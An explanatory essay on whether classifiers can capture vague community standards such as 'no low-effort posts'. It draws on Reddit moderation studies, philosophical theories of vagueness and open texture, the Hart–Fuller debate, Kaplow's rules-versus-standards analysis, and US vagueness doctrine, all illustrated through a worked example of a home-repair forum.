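# Whether a classifier can capture vague community standards, and how rule systems handle ambiguity

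## Norms, rules and classifiers: the basic ideas

A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group may or must do. Groups write some norms down, and newcomers learn the rest by watching what happens to people who break them. "Be civil" and "no low-effort posts" are norms on most online discussion forums. Most members could give an example of a breach of either, but few could say exactly what counts as one. Forum moderators, often unpaid volunteers, receive more posts than they can read, so many want software to apply these norms for them. Can anyone turn such a standard into exact rules, or train a program to recognise breaches from examples? And what should happen to the cases that stay unclear?

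A community standard is the norm a community applies in practice, and its written rules may state only part of it. Standards differ sharply between communities. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of r/RoastMe, a forum where members invite insults about their appearance; the same insult would break the civility rule almost anywhere else. A rule, in the strict sense, is a written test that specifies in advance which facts settle a case. "Every post must include a photograph" is a rule in this sense. "No low-effort posts" is much less of one, because it doesn't specify which facts count as effort. Forums list both under "Rules", and moderation researchers call both rules too. A norm classifier is any system that takes content or conduct, with its context, and returns a verdict on whether it violates a norm.

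The problem is easiest to see on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own moderators and rules. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, collected 34,342 rule texts from 2,281 subreddits, covering 2011 to 2023. The rules range from fairly exact ("Do not post users' personal information") to vague ("don't be a dick"). The most common category, rules about off-topic and low-effort posts, made up about a quarter of all rule instances in their monthly counts. That share is approximate because a language model sorted the rules, and it matched the human majority on only 67% of a test sample.

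Companies that build AI models face a similar difficulty. They write principles for a model's conduct, such as honesty or avoiding harm, and then train the model on them or grade its answers against them. A person or program has to decide whether a given answer complies. AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf by sending messages or editing files, also enter communities with their own customs. An agent that posts a question to a forum should meet that forum's standards for questions, which its developer may not know.

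### A running example

Take a forum on home repair with a rule that reads "No low-effort posts", and three posts on it:

- A member titles a post "help" and writes "it broke" underneath, with no picture. This is a clear violation.
- A member describes a leaking tap, names the model, lists the repairs already tried, attaches a photograph of the worn part and asks which washer fits. This is a clear non-violation.
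- A member uploads a sharp photograph of a cracked ceiling with one line of text: "Should I worry about this?" This is the borderline case. The picture may hold everything an expert needs, but the author wrote five words and left out the age of the house.

Real forums try to be more specific. The low-effort rule of r/santamonica, which Kachwala and colleagues reproduce, asks for an "adequate and accurate description" and warns members not to treat the forum as a personal research assistant. On r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, comments must "contribute meaningfully", and moderators remove those that are only links, jokes or expressions of agreement. One comment they removed read "Big word brain hurt. Me smash." Either rule would exclude the "it broke" post, but the ceiling post would remain undecided, because it is as unclear what counts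 as "adequate" or "meaningfully" as what counts as "effort".

### Vagueness, ambiguity, contested norms and missing context

People often run together four different reasons for being unsure about a case.

Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary to a term's application. Suppose the author of the ceiling post adds the age of the house, then the date the crack appeared, then its length. At some stage the post clearly satisfies the rule, yet no single added fact seems to carry it across. (Even a well-defined term can meet a case its authors did not foresee, a possibility that philosophers call open texture.)

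A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings, each of which may be precise. In a rule about posts, for example, the word "posts" may cover only the messages that open a discussion, or it may include replies as well. A reply of "thanks, that fixed it" could break the rule only on the wider reading. Reddit avoids this problem by marking in its rule records whether a rule applies to posts, comments or both, according to *Watch Your Language* (2023), a study of language models as moderators. The phrase "interpretive ambiguity" is broader and covers any text that reasonable readers apply differently, so it includes vagueness.

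A norm is contested when members disagree about what is acceptable, not only about wording. Everyone on the repair forum may agree that a joke picture of a badly hung door takes little effort, but half of them may want such pictures removed while the other half visit the forum to see them. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) found a mild case by asking members to rate their support for each of the forum's rules on a five-point scale. The rule against accusing others of arguing in bad faith averaged 3.5, and the other four averaged between 4.1 and 4.5.

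Context is missing when whoever decides lacks a fact that would settle the matter. "Yes, both of them" looks like an empty reply without the question it answers, "Did you close both valves?" Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, found that phrases such as "should I use" predicted removal on r/fantasyfootball, which bans separate threads about a member's own team. Their data did not record what kind of thread each comment was in, so they could not check whether the comments had broken that rule.

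Keeping the four apart is useful because their remedies differ. Clearer wording resolves ambiguity but doesn't settle a contested norm. More context helps only when context was missing. Koshy and colleagues had four r/ChangeMyView moderators judge 134 old comments. Two moderators judged each comment, and they could see the parent comment and the original post. The moderators asked for more information in only a few cases, yet they disagreed on 14% of the comments. The pilot was small, but missing context can't explain much of that disagreement.

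### The task stated formally

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, set the task out compactly, and their version needs only a symbol for context. Let $x$ be the content, $c$ its context (the thread above it, say, or an attached image) and $R = \{r_1, \dots, r_m\}$ the rules that apply. A norm classifier is then a function

$$f(x, c, R) = y, \qquad y \in \{0, 1, \dots, m\},$$

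where $y = 0$ means "no violation" and $y = j$ means "violates rule $r_j$". There are two questions in this. The easier one asks only whether $y$ differs from 0, and the harder one asks for the right $j$.

If the repair forum has the rules "Be civil" ($r_1$), "No low-effort posts" ($r_2$) and "Home repair only" ($r_3$), the "it broke" post should get 2 and the tap post 0. The function must also return 0 or 2 for the ceiling post, because it has no value for "unclear". A system that can decline to answer needs another output, abstention, which passes the case to somebody else.

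Requiring a single answer also causes problems when a message breaks several rules at once. Mazzoni and Failla had to drop 175 sentences from a test set built on Facebook's hate-speech policy because each fell under more than one heading. Kachwala and colleagues reproduce a comment from a Santa Monica thread about a hotel development. One user tells another "You must work for Dell" and then calls Dell "a right wing a-hole". The moderators had cited the rule against calling people paid shills. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose "Respect other redditors", and the scoring counted that as an error, although a moderator could plausibly have defended either answer.

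There are three main designs for $f$. A rule-based classifier applies handwritten conditions, as Reddit's AutoModerator does when it removes comments that contain a listed word. A learned classifier gets its decision boundary from training on labelled examples, typically old comments that moderators removed or left up. A policy-reading classifier is a learned classifier that receives the written rules as input each time it decides. For example, the model in *Watch Your Language* received a subreddit's numbered rules and had to name the ones a comment broke.

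### Three targets: text, enforcement and members' judgment

A classifier that "captures the standard" could match the written text, the decisions of the people who enforce it, or the judgment of community members. These differ, and the clearest evidence is a survey by Koshy and colleagues. They showed 798 r/ChangeMyView users old comments that somebody had reported. Participants said what they would do with each comment, predicted what the moderators would do and later, with the rules in front of them, marked which rules applied.

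Support for the text of the rules was high, with more than 70% of participants giving at least four points out of five for four of the five rules. Support for enforcement was weaker. The correlation between members' opinions and the moderators' decisions ranged from about .15 to .45 depending on the rule, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Under the rule that a direct reply must challenge the poster's view, participants expected removal 39% of the time, but moderators had removed 80%. When participants could see the rules, their overall rate of calling violations rose close to the moderators' rate for every rule but one, but the match on individual comments hardly improved. So participants could learn from the text roughly how strict the forum was, but not which comments moderators would remove. These results come from one forum, the only one of 20 that agreed to the whole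 study, and reported comments are likely to be more disputable than most.

Moderators enforce some norms that nobody wrote down. According to *Venire* (2024), which describes a tool for moderator teams, interview studies have found that moderators work out shared guidelines over time, often after a specific incident, and that many new moderators get little training and learn the norms as they go. Kim and colleagues looked for these unwritten criteria by training a separate classifier on each subreddit's past removals. On r/Games, a video-game forum, moderators had often removed comments that criticised game companies, which a reader of the usual rules on civility or quality would not have predicted. In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained the word "mod", which no ordinary rule list bans. The true rate is probably lower, because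 removed comments made up half of that dataset by design.

Enforcers don't always agree with one another either. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied moderation logs from 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial, and found that moderators reversed one another in about one case in seven. In one example, AutoModerator removed a comment because of a word filter, a human moderator restored it, and a second human removed it again. Alipour and colleagues treat the last action as the correct one, which is reasonable but only a convention. Bots also took 44% of all the actions in these logs, so a classifier trained on the logs would partly learn to imitate a word filter.

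Votes are the usual evidence of members' judgment. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) took 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and compared those in the top 5% by score with those below the 70th percentile. Ranking the comments from least to most toxic put a highly rated comment above a lower-rated one about 45% of the time, no better than chance, so members clearly value something other than the absence of toxicity. But the dataset leaves out comments that moderators had removed, so it can't be used to determine whether members would have kept them.

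On the repair forum, the three targets might differ on the ceiling post. The text of the rules doesn't settle whether the post is allowed. The moderators may usually remove photographs posted without the age of the house, while the members may vote this one to the top because they enjoy diagnosing cracks. A classifier that reproduces the moderators' habit would then predict enforcement correctly but misjudge what the members want.

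### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 1,000 posts arrive at the repair forum and that moderators label 50 of them violations. (Kim and colleagues put the share of Reddit comments that moderators act on at about 5%.) A classifier then goes through the same posts, with these invented results:

| | Moderators: violation | Moderators: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 30 | 30 | 60 |
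| Classifier passes the post | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts on which classifier and label agree: (30 + 920) / 1,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are violations, 30 / 60, or 50%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, 30 / 50, or 60%. F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean,

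$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 + 0.6} \approx 0.55,$$

which stays low if either of the two is low. All four figures take the labels as correct. If the members had done the labelling instead, the counts could change a good deal without any change in the classifier.

Accuracy is misleading when violations are rare. A program that never flags anything would also score 95% on these 1,000 posts, but its recall would be zero. For this reason many researchers, including Kachwala and colleagues, test on sets in which half the items are violations. On such a set, a program that always answers "No rules broken" gets only 50% accuracy.

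But balanced sets make a classifier's precision look higher than it is in use. With the same error rates, the classifier from the table would flag 300 of 500 violations and about 16 of 500 acceptable posts, so its precision would rise from 50% to about 95%. On the live forum, half the posts it flagged would still be acceptable to the moderators.

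## Why a community standard resists exact definition

The moderators of the repair forum could try to settle the case of the ceiling post by defining "low-effort" exactly. Philosophers and lawyers studied the obstacles to exact definition long before online forums existed, often using simpler examples, such as a heap of grain, a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or a truck in a park.

### The sorites argument

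Take the post that reads "it broke" and add relevant details one at a time: the name of the appliance, its age, the noise it makes. Let $L(n)$ mean "a post with $n$ relevant details is low-effort". The argument has three steps:

1. $L(0)$ is true. A post with no details is low-effort.
2. For every $n$, if $L(n)$ is true, so is $L(n+1)$. One more detail never turns a low-effort post into an acceptable one.
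3. So $L(n)$ is true for every $n$, and a post with forty relevant details is low-effort.

The sorites paradox is named after the Greek word for a heap because its classic version starts from a single grain of wheat and concludes that a million grains don't make a heap. Both premises look right, but the conclusion is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) credits the puzzle to the fourth-century BC philosopher Eubulides.

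Rejecting the second premise, that adding one detail never stops a post from being low-effort, also creates a problem. If a post with no details is low-effort and a post with forty isn't, there must be a largest number of details that a low-effort post can have. Anyone who sets that number at six has to explain why adding a seventh detail changes the post's status.

The moderators can announce that a post needs seven details. That gives them an exact rule, but they chose the number rather than finding it in the forum's practice. Members can still think that a particular post with six details was fine.

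### Three accounts of a borderline case

Philosophers disagree about what is true of a borderline case, and each answer would call for a different output from a classifier.

According to the epistemic theory, premise 2 is false because there is a sharp boundary, though nobody can locate it. Timothy Williamson, one of its defenders, holds that the way speakers use a word fixes the boundary, but that no one can know all the speakers' dispositions or how their use determines the boundary. Looking harder doesn't help, he argues, because where knowledge is inexact, we can know that a post is low-effort only if slightly better posts are low-effort too. A correct verdict right beside the line is therefore luck. Even supporters grant that the theory is hard to believe.

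A classifier built on this view should return a probability. An output of 0.6 would mean 60% confidence that the post lies on the low-effort side of a real line. Nobody could check that figure, because on this theory nobody has the true answers near the line. People can only check whether moderators labelled about 60% of such posts low-effort, so the output is a forecast of what moderators will do.

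Degree theories drop the line and let truth come in amounts. Suppose $L(n)$ is true to degree $1 - n/40$, so that a post with ten details is low-effort to degree 0.75 and a post with eleven to degree 0.725. In a standard system that goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional whose parts have degrees $a$ and $b$ has the degree

$$\text{if } A \text{ then } B \;=\; \min(1,\; 1 - a + b),$$

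which for the step from ten details to eleven is $1 - 0.75 + 0.725 = 0.975$. Every other step comes out the same. Each is so nearly true that people accept it, but the small losses accumulate over forty steps until $L(40)$ has degree 0.

A classifier that treats a standard as a matter of degree outputs a score, which differs from a probability even when the two numbers are equal. If 0.5 is the probability that a post meets the standard, a moderator should weigh the risk of removing an acceptable post against the risk of approving an unacceptable one. If 0.5 is the degree to which the post meets the standard, there is no hidden fact to get wrong, and the moderator might choose a response between removal and approval, such as asking for more detail. One objection to using degrees is that somebody has to justify the numbers. It is also doubtful that all posts fall on one scale. A post with a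 sharp photograph and five words may not be comparable in effort to one with three careful paragraphs and no photograph, but their scores would still rank one above the other or make them equal.

Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine and Rosanna Keefe have defended, treats a vague word as one that its users have not finished defining. They could finish the job in many ways, and a way is admissible if it gets the clear cases right. A sentence is true if it comes out true on every admissible sharpening and false if it comes out false on every one. Here are three possible sharpenings of "low-effort", applied to the three posts from the repair forum:

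| A post is low-effort if it ... | "It broke" | Cracked ceiling | Leaking tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| has fewer than ten words of text | yes | yes | no |
| has no photograph | yes | no | no |
| omits the age or model of the thing to repair | yes | yes | no |

The ceiling post is low-effort on two sharpenings and acceptable on the other, so neither verdict is true, and the right output is an explicit "undetermined". Premise 2 of the sorites is false on this account because every sharpening has a cut-off, although no one number is the cut-off on all of them. Critics find it hard to accept that "there is a last low-effort number" is true when it is not true of any particular number.

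They also point out that "admissible" is vague. No sharp line separates the clear cases from the undetermined ones, just as none separated low-effort posts from the rest. A classifier with a third output therefore has two debatable borders instead of one. Whoever sets the threshold for abstention is making a choice, though that is no reason to give up abstention.

Classifiers are usually scored by counting correct and incorrect flags, which assumes without argument that every post has a right label. That assumption fits the epistemic theory much better than the other two.

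People's verdicts may also shift as they judge a series of posts. Diana Raffman has suggested that when a speaker finally switches from "low-effort" to "acceptable" at some post, they become disposed to call the few posts before it acceptable as well. Critics answer that this is a point about psychology and does not solve the logical puzzle. But if she is right about the psychology, the labels on borderline posts will depend partly on the order in which the labeller saw them.

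### Open texture

Even if the moderators settle every borderline case they can think of, an unforeseen case can still defeat their definition. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this problem in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his main examples, in which someone checks that there is a cat next door and the animal later grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. The established use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether the animal is still a cat, because nobody had a reason to decide.

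Waismann distinguished vagueness from what he called open texture. "Heap" is vague because people apply it inconsistently. "Gold" seems exact, but chemists might one day find a substance that passes every test for gold and emits a new kind of radiation. He thought more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture, because no rule can cover a possibility that nobody has foreseen.

Many philosophers make an exception for words like "gold" because they think such words track a real division in nature, which science can discover. Shapiro and Roberts leave open whether this is right. The exception would not apply to "civil" or "low-effort" anyway, since no science will discover their true boundary.

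Shapiro and Roberts add that open texture often appears when something people took for granted stops being true. The meaning of "mother" was settled while the woman who produced the egg, the woman who carried the child and the woman who raised it were normally the same person. Similarly, a repair forum that measured effort by length and detail assumed that long, detailed posts took work to write. That assumption fails when a member has a language model write 400 fluent words about a tap. Moderators can still apply the old definition, but the reasons for it no longer hold. As speakers can with "mother", they can rule on the new case, let "low-effort" mean different things in different discussions, or write a separate rule about machine-written posts.

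Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann confuses what a word means with what we can know, and that he seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. The second objection matters for classifiers because, if people can also draw boundaries by example and correction, a norm that nobody has managed to define may still be teachable.

### Vehicles in the park

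Lawyers know these problems from a hypothetical rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, proposed it in his lecture *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not use them to communicate. The core is surrounded by a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard case and lack others.

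Hart wrote that in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a word applies, "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". His classifier was a human judge, applying a rule such as a ban on vehicles in a park. The judge can't deduce the answer, because deduction only works once "vehicle" has a given meaning. Hart described a judge who avoids the choice by taking three features of a standard car (it runs on land, carries a person and moves under its own power) and treating them as the definition everywhere. That judge must ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles. A moderator who reduces "low-effort" to a word count makes the same mistake. Hart's remedy was for judges to decide penumbral cases in light of a social aim and simply apply the rule in core cases.

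Lon Fuller, his opponent at Harvard, argued that even the core can't be applied without considering the rule's purpose. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked about patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary standard, yet few people would think the rule was meant for it. Fuller argued that an ordinary car seems an easy case because it would defeat any purpose the rule might plausibly have, such as quiet or safety, so nobody needs to ask which purpose applies.

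Another of Fuller's examples is closer to moderation. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, and the police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train, sitting upright and snoring. The other had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller would fine the second man, even though only the passenger slept, so a filter that matched the word "sleep" to the facts would get both cases wrong.

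Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, read Fuller as claiming that nobody can ever tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. A single rule that people apply by its wording alone would disprove that claim, while Hart's view survives if some rules work that way some of the time. The narrower point useful to a forum is that, on posts like the truck, a rule's wording and its purpose lead to different verdicts, and somebody has to decide which one the classifier should follow.

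### Over- and under-inclusion

Frederick Schauer named the two ways in which a rule's wording can fail to match its purpose. A rule is over-inclusive when it prohibits conduct that doesn't harm its purpose, and under-inclusive when it permits conduct that does. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) illustrates both with a man who bans shoes indoors because he wants a clean flat. His rule is over-inclusive because it forbids a friend's clean, brand-new shoes, and under-inclusive because it lets in another friend who has walked barefoot through mud.

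When a rule is scored against its purpose, precision and recall measure the two ways it can fail. Suppose a repair forum removes every post without a photograph, to spare experts questions they can't answer. Removing an answerable question about paint lowers the rule's precision, and keeping a blurred picture with no explanation lowers its recall.

Schauer still defended rules of this kind. Following the text takes less time and effort than working out the best result in every case, and people who try to work it out make mistakes too. A moderator who ignores the photograph rule whenever it seems pointless will sometimes misjudge whether it is. When moderators apply a rule as written, members can also predict the outcome, even if they disagree about what the forum is for.

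### How people weigh text against purpose

Struchiner and colleagues based four experiments on the Hart–Fuller dispute, using volunteers recruited through social media. In the first, 272 people read that a restaurant owner had banned dogs after one annoyed the customers. Each participant judged four cases from a set of eight. Almost everyone said that a misbehaved dog broke the rule, and 7% said that a goldfish did. The figure was 27% for a robot dog that acted like a nuisance and 90% for a quiet dog that looked like a toy.

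In the guide dog case, 48% of participants said the rule was broken, just over half the share who said so for the quiet dog. Yet participants rated the two animals about equally on whether each was a dog and how much it bothered customers, so neither the rule's text nor its stated purpose explains the gap. Many participants seem to have applied an exception for guide dogs that the owner never mentioned.

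The second experiment varied text and purpose separately. Two hundred people judged cases under four rules, which concerned shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and phones in class. The estimated shares who saw a violation were:

| | Purpose violated | Purpose respected |
|---|---|---|
| Text violated | 93% | 62% |
| Text respected | 22% | 4% |

Both text and purpose influenced participants' judgments, but text had more influence. Participants with legal training showed the same pattern. The vehicles rule was the one exception, because the researchers had chosen a toy car as their harmless vehicle and participants mostly didn't think it was a vehicle. Struchiner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the breaches of text and purpose were equally serious, so the whole comparison calls for caution.

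The balance between wording and morality shifted in borderline cases. In the third experiment, 175 people judged 24 such cases, with separate groups rating whether the person had broken the rule, had violated its text or deserved moral blame. In one case, the law banned sending text messages while driving, and a driver caused a crash while dictating a message to his phone. Across the cases, verdicts on the rule correlated with violation of the text at .55 and with blame at .61, so morality mattered about as much as wording. Only about ten people rated each case on each question, so the figures for single cases are unreliable.

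The fourth experiment, with 364 people, tested whether the shift came from the harder cases or from the way the researchers had asked. It used clear cases and varied the questions, with answers on a seven-point scale. When participants did not also rate the person's blame, they treated harmless breaches of the text (3.46) and harmful evasions of it (3.54) alike. When they did, harmless breaches rose to 4.58 and evasions stayed at 3.45. Apparently people read the rule more literally when they can record their moral view separately. The ordinary idea of a rule may contain both text and purpose, or it may contain only text, with moral feeling interfering with its use. The data fit both explanations. Either way, a team that asks labellers "Does this break the rule?" can expect different labels if the form also asks "Is this bad?"

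*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) extended earlier work with a survey experiment at 15 field sites in different countries and cultures. It found a widespread preference for the letter of a rule over its spirit, though the strength of that preference varied markedly between sites. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral views aside. The studies had 5,794 participants in total and included a game in which two players had to give matching answers without talking to each other. The incentive to match made players more literal. Hannikainen and colleagues explain this by the need for a focal point, an answer that each player can expect the other to choose. A moderation team under pressure to be consistent may drift towards literal readings for the same reason, and its higher agreement would then not show that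 it serves the rule's purpose any better.

Yes-or-no questions also hide differences of degree. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* demonstrates an alternative in which participants see two potential vehicles at a time and pick the better example of a vehicle or, in a second condition, the worse violation. The researchers use many such choices to calculate a score for each object, which gives the numbers in a degree theory at least some basis in people's judgments.

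### When to fix the content of a norm

If exact rules miss their purpose and vague standards leave people guessing, the choice between them may come down to cost. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, argued this in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In his account, lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, but leave the content of a standard for a judge to fill in afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write, and a standard costs more each time somebody applies it.

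With $F$ for the cost of writing the norm, $a$ for the cost of applying it to one post, $e$ for the share of wrong decisions and $k$ for the cost of each, the total cost over $n$ posts is

$$C = F + n\,(a + e\,k).$$

Suppose the repair forum compares a detailed rule with its present standard, and that "wrong" means contrary to the purpose of the norm. The figures are invented:

| | Detailed rule | "No low-effort posts" |
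|---|---|---|
| Writing it | 2,400 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Applying it to one post | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Wrong decisions | 10% | 4% |

If a wrong decision leads to 20 minutes of complaints and repair, the rule takes 3 minutes a post and the standard takes 5.8. The time saved makes up for the rule's extra 2,340 minutes of writing after about 836 posts, so the rule is worth writing only for a forum that expects more posts than that. If a wrong decision leads to 100 minutes of complaints and repair, the rule takes 11 minutes a post and the standard takes 9, so the rule never makes up for the extra writing time.

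Kaplow also considered the burden on the people who must obey. A member can check a post against a detailed rule in seconds but has to guess whether it meets the standard. He warned against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard and blaming the errors on rules in general, since lawmakers can write subtle rules if they are willing to commit the resources.

If a classifier could apply the standard in almost no time, the rule would lose its advantage of four minutes a post, and the comparison would depend mainly on the error rates. The standard would then be the better choice in this example, provided that the classifier made no more mistakes with it than the moderators do.

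### Can anyone write down moral competence?

Kaplow assumed that lawmakers could write the detailed rule with enough effort, but the philosopher John McDowell denied in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that this is possible in ethics. Suppose a kind person, who reliably sees what kindness requires, tried to put this understanding into a set of rules. McDowell argued that cases would sooner or later turn up in which following the rules mechanically would strike that person as wrong. This could happen without any change of mind, because the rules never expressed everything the person understood.

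McDowell used an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to challenge the natural assumption that a person who applies a concept consistently must be following some rule, even an unconscious one. A pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does well up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and sincerely believes that this is going on in the same way. Any formula we give the pupil could be misunderstood in a similar way. On this view, the rest of us agree because training and a common form of life give us a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If arithmetic rests on that shared sense, we can't call moral judgment irrational for lacking a formula.

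The argument about virtue also applies to a more modest standard like civility. An experienced moderator can tell friendly teasing from contempt, and would probably find exceptions to any list of banned phrases.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected to the view that the cases a moral word covers share no pattern. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, mostly in agreement with one another. They argued that this would be a miracle unless the cases had something in common for learners to pick up. The pattern may be far too complicated to put into a sentence. A learned classifier, for example, holds millions of numerical weights that no one could recite as a rule, but it can still give the verdict that moderators would give. A machine could therefore learn a norm even if nobody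 can state it as a list of rules.

This reply shows that a pattern probably exists, but not that a given set of examples is enough to identify it. Many functions agree on all the old posts but diverge on new ones, as the pupil diverged at 1,000. Ordinary tests can miss the divergence because accuracy hardly falls when a classifier fails only on a rare kind of post.

The reply also assumes that there is one practice to learn, which is doubtful where moderators reverse one another in about one case in seven, as Alipour and colleagues found. The kind person McDowell describes gets things right and can recognize an earlier judgment as a mistake, but a classifier trained on a forum's decisions learns to reproduce those decisions, including any the moderators would now regret.

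### Vague standards in American law

American courts sometimes choose a vague standard on purpose. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court set out a three-part test for whether sexual material is obscene and so falls outside the constitutional protection of speech. A jury asks whether the average person, "applying contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex; whether the work shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines; and whether the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

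The Court deliberately left the standard local. Chief Justice Burger saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to tolerate what people in Las Vegas or New York accept. The jury, as a sample of the community, decides what the standard is after the alleged offence. But the Court limited the jury's discretion. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), it reversed a Georgia jury's conviction of a theatre manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film, because no jury could reasonably find that film patently offensive. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), it ruled that serious value depends on what a reasonable person would find, not on community standards. The resulting test combines written definitions, local judgment and review by higher courts.

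Justice Brennan wrote the Court's main obscenity opinion in 1957. In a 1973 dissent, after sixteen years of attempts to define obscenity, he wrote that he no longer believed any definition could make clear enough to people what the law forbids.

His complaint appeals to the void-for-vagueness doctrine, under which courts strike down a law that is too unclear. People need fair notice of what the law forbids, and police and juries need enough guidance to keep them from enforcing it arbitrarily. (For milder doubts, courts have the rule of lenity, which favours the defendant.) In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971) the Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and annoy passers-by. The Court reasoned that different things annoy different people, so the ordinance set no standard at all. A year later, in *Grayned v. City of Rockford*,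 it upheld a ban on noise that disturbs a school in session. "Disturbs" is hardly more exact than "annoys", but the judges could measure it against the normal work of a school. The method resembles Fuller's. By the same reasoning, a forum that bans posts "too thin for anyone to diagnose the fault" has a better standard than one that bans "annoying" posts, though both are vague.

A law can be too vague to enforce even when some cases clearly fall under it. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that involve "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Some crimes plainly qualify, and the government argued that this was enough to make the clause valid, but the Court disagreed. It had tried in four earlier cases to find a workable test for the clause, and each attempt had left lower courts divided.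 The Court objected that judges had to estimate the risk of an imaginary "ordinary case" of each crime. It did not cast doubt on the many laws under which a jury judges the risk in what a defendant actually did.

This doctrine does not bind private forums, but its two concerns apply to them as well, and a learned classifier may satisfy one without the other. It can remove one source of arbitrary enforcement by treating the same post the same way whichever moderator is on duty. But a member cannot tell in advance from the classifier's weights whether the ceiling photograph will stay up.

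## Turning a standard into written rules

Most communities have a list of rules that a member can check before posting the ceiling photograph. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 subreddits and tracked them from April 2018 to December 2023. The median subreddit had seven rules. At any given time, about 75% of the subreddits had a rule on spam or low-quality posts, and 72% had one on respect for others. Only 44% had a rule on format, such as requiring a title to begin with a certain tag.

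Yet format rules seem to be popular. Leibmann and colleagues used a language model to sort 3.8 million posts and comments about moderation into positive, neutral and negative. After adjusting for each subreddit's size and topic, they found that members spoke more favourably of moderation in subreddits that had format rules, and in those where some rules told members what to do ("Be nice") rather than what to avoid. The rules may not be the cause, since moderators who put effort into their rules may do other things well too. When a subreddit added a rule, the share of positive comments rose by 0.61 percentage points, and the effect wore off after about six months.

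Researchers struggle to sort rules by type. In *Federating Governance*, Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026) studied 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers on Mastodon, a social network of independently run communities. They stopped separating rules that prescribe behavior from rules that forbid it because so many do both. They also dropped "low-quality content" and other topics that were too narrow or ambiguous and overlapped with the rest.

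### Drafting a rule against low-effort posts

Suppose the repair forum's moderators decide to write down what they mean by "effort". They start with old posts, because they can agree more easily on whether a post should have stayed up than on a definition. They pick six on which the whole team agrees. They leave out the ceiling photograph, because a case they disagree on can't show whether a draft rule is right.

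Next they state the standard's purpose, which is to spare experts from spending time on posts nobody could answer. Then they write three drafts and compare each with their decisions on the six posts.

| Old post | Moderators | Draft 1: at least 20 words | Draft 2: a photograph | Draft 3: object and problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It broke", no photograph | remove | remove | remove | remove |
| Leaking tap, with model, repairs tried and photograph | keep | keep | keep | keep |
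| Sharp photograph of a screw, "Which screwdriver fits this?" | keep | remove (wrong) | keep | keep |
| "Can I paint over gloss without sanding it?", no photograph | keep | remove (wrong) | remove (wrong) | keep |
| 300 words of complaint about a boiler that "never works", no photograph | remove | keep (wrong) | remove | remove |
| Blurred photograph, "Any ideas?" | remove | remove | keep (wrong) | remove |

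Draft 1 gets half the posts wrong because it measures how much a member types, and a member can satisfy it by padding. Draft 2 does a little better, but it wrongly covers the question about paint and misses the blurred photograph.

For draft 3, the moderators ask what an expert looks for in a post and split the standard into parts that anyone can observe. The draft reads: "A post must name or clearly show the object or job, and must describe a symptom or ask about a particular task or part." This matches all six decisions if the moderators define "symptom". Without a definition, the owner of the boiler will say that "never works" is one. The moderators define a symptom as something specific that the member has seen, heard, smelled or measured, and they allow the member to show it in a photograph.

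"Clearly show" is still vague. The moderators could require a minimum resolution, but even a very sharp photograph may show the wrong side of the boiler, so they keep the phrase. In Draft 3, the vagueness matters only for doubtful photographs, whereas the vagueness of "effort" affected every post.

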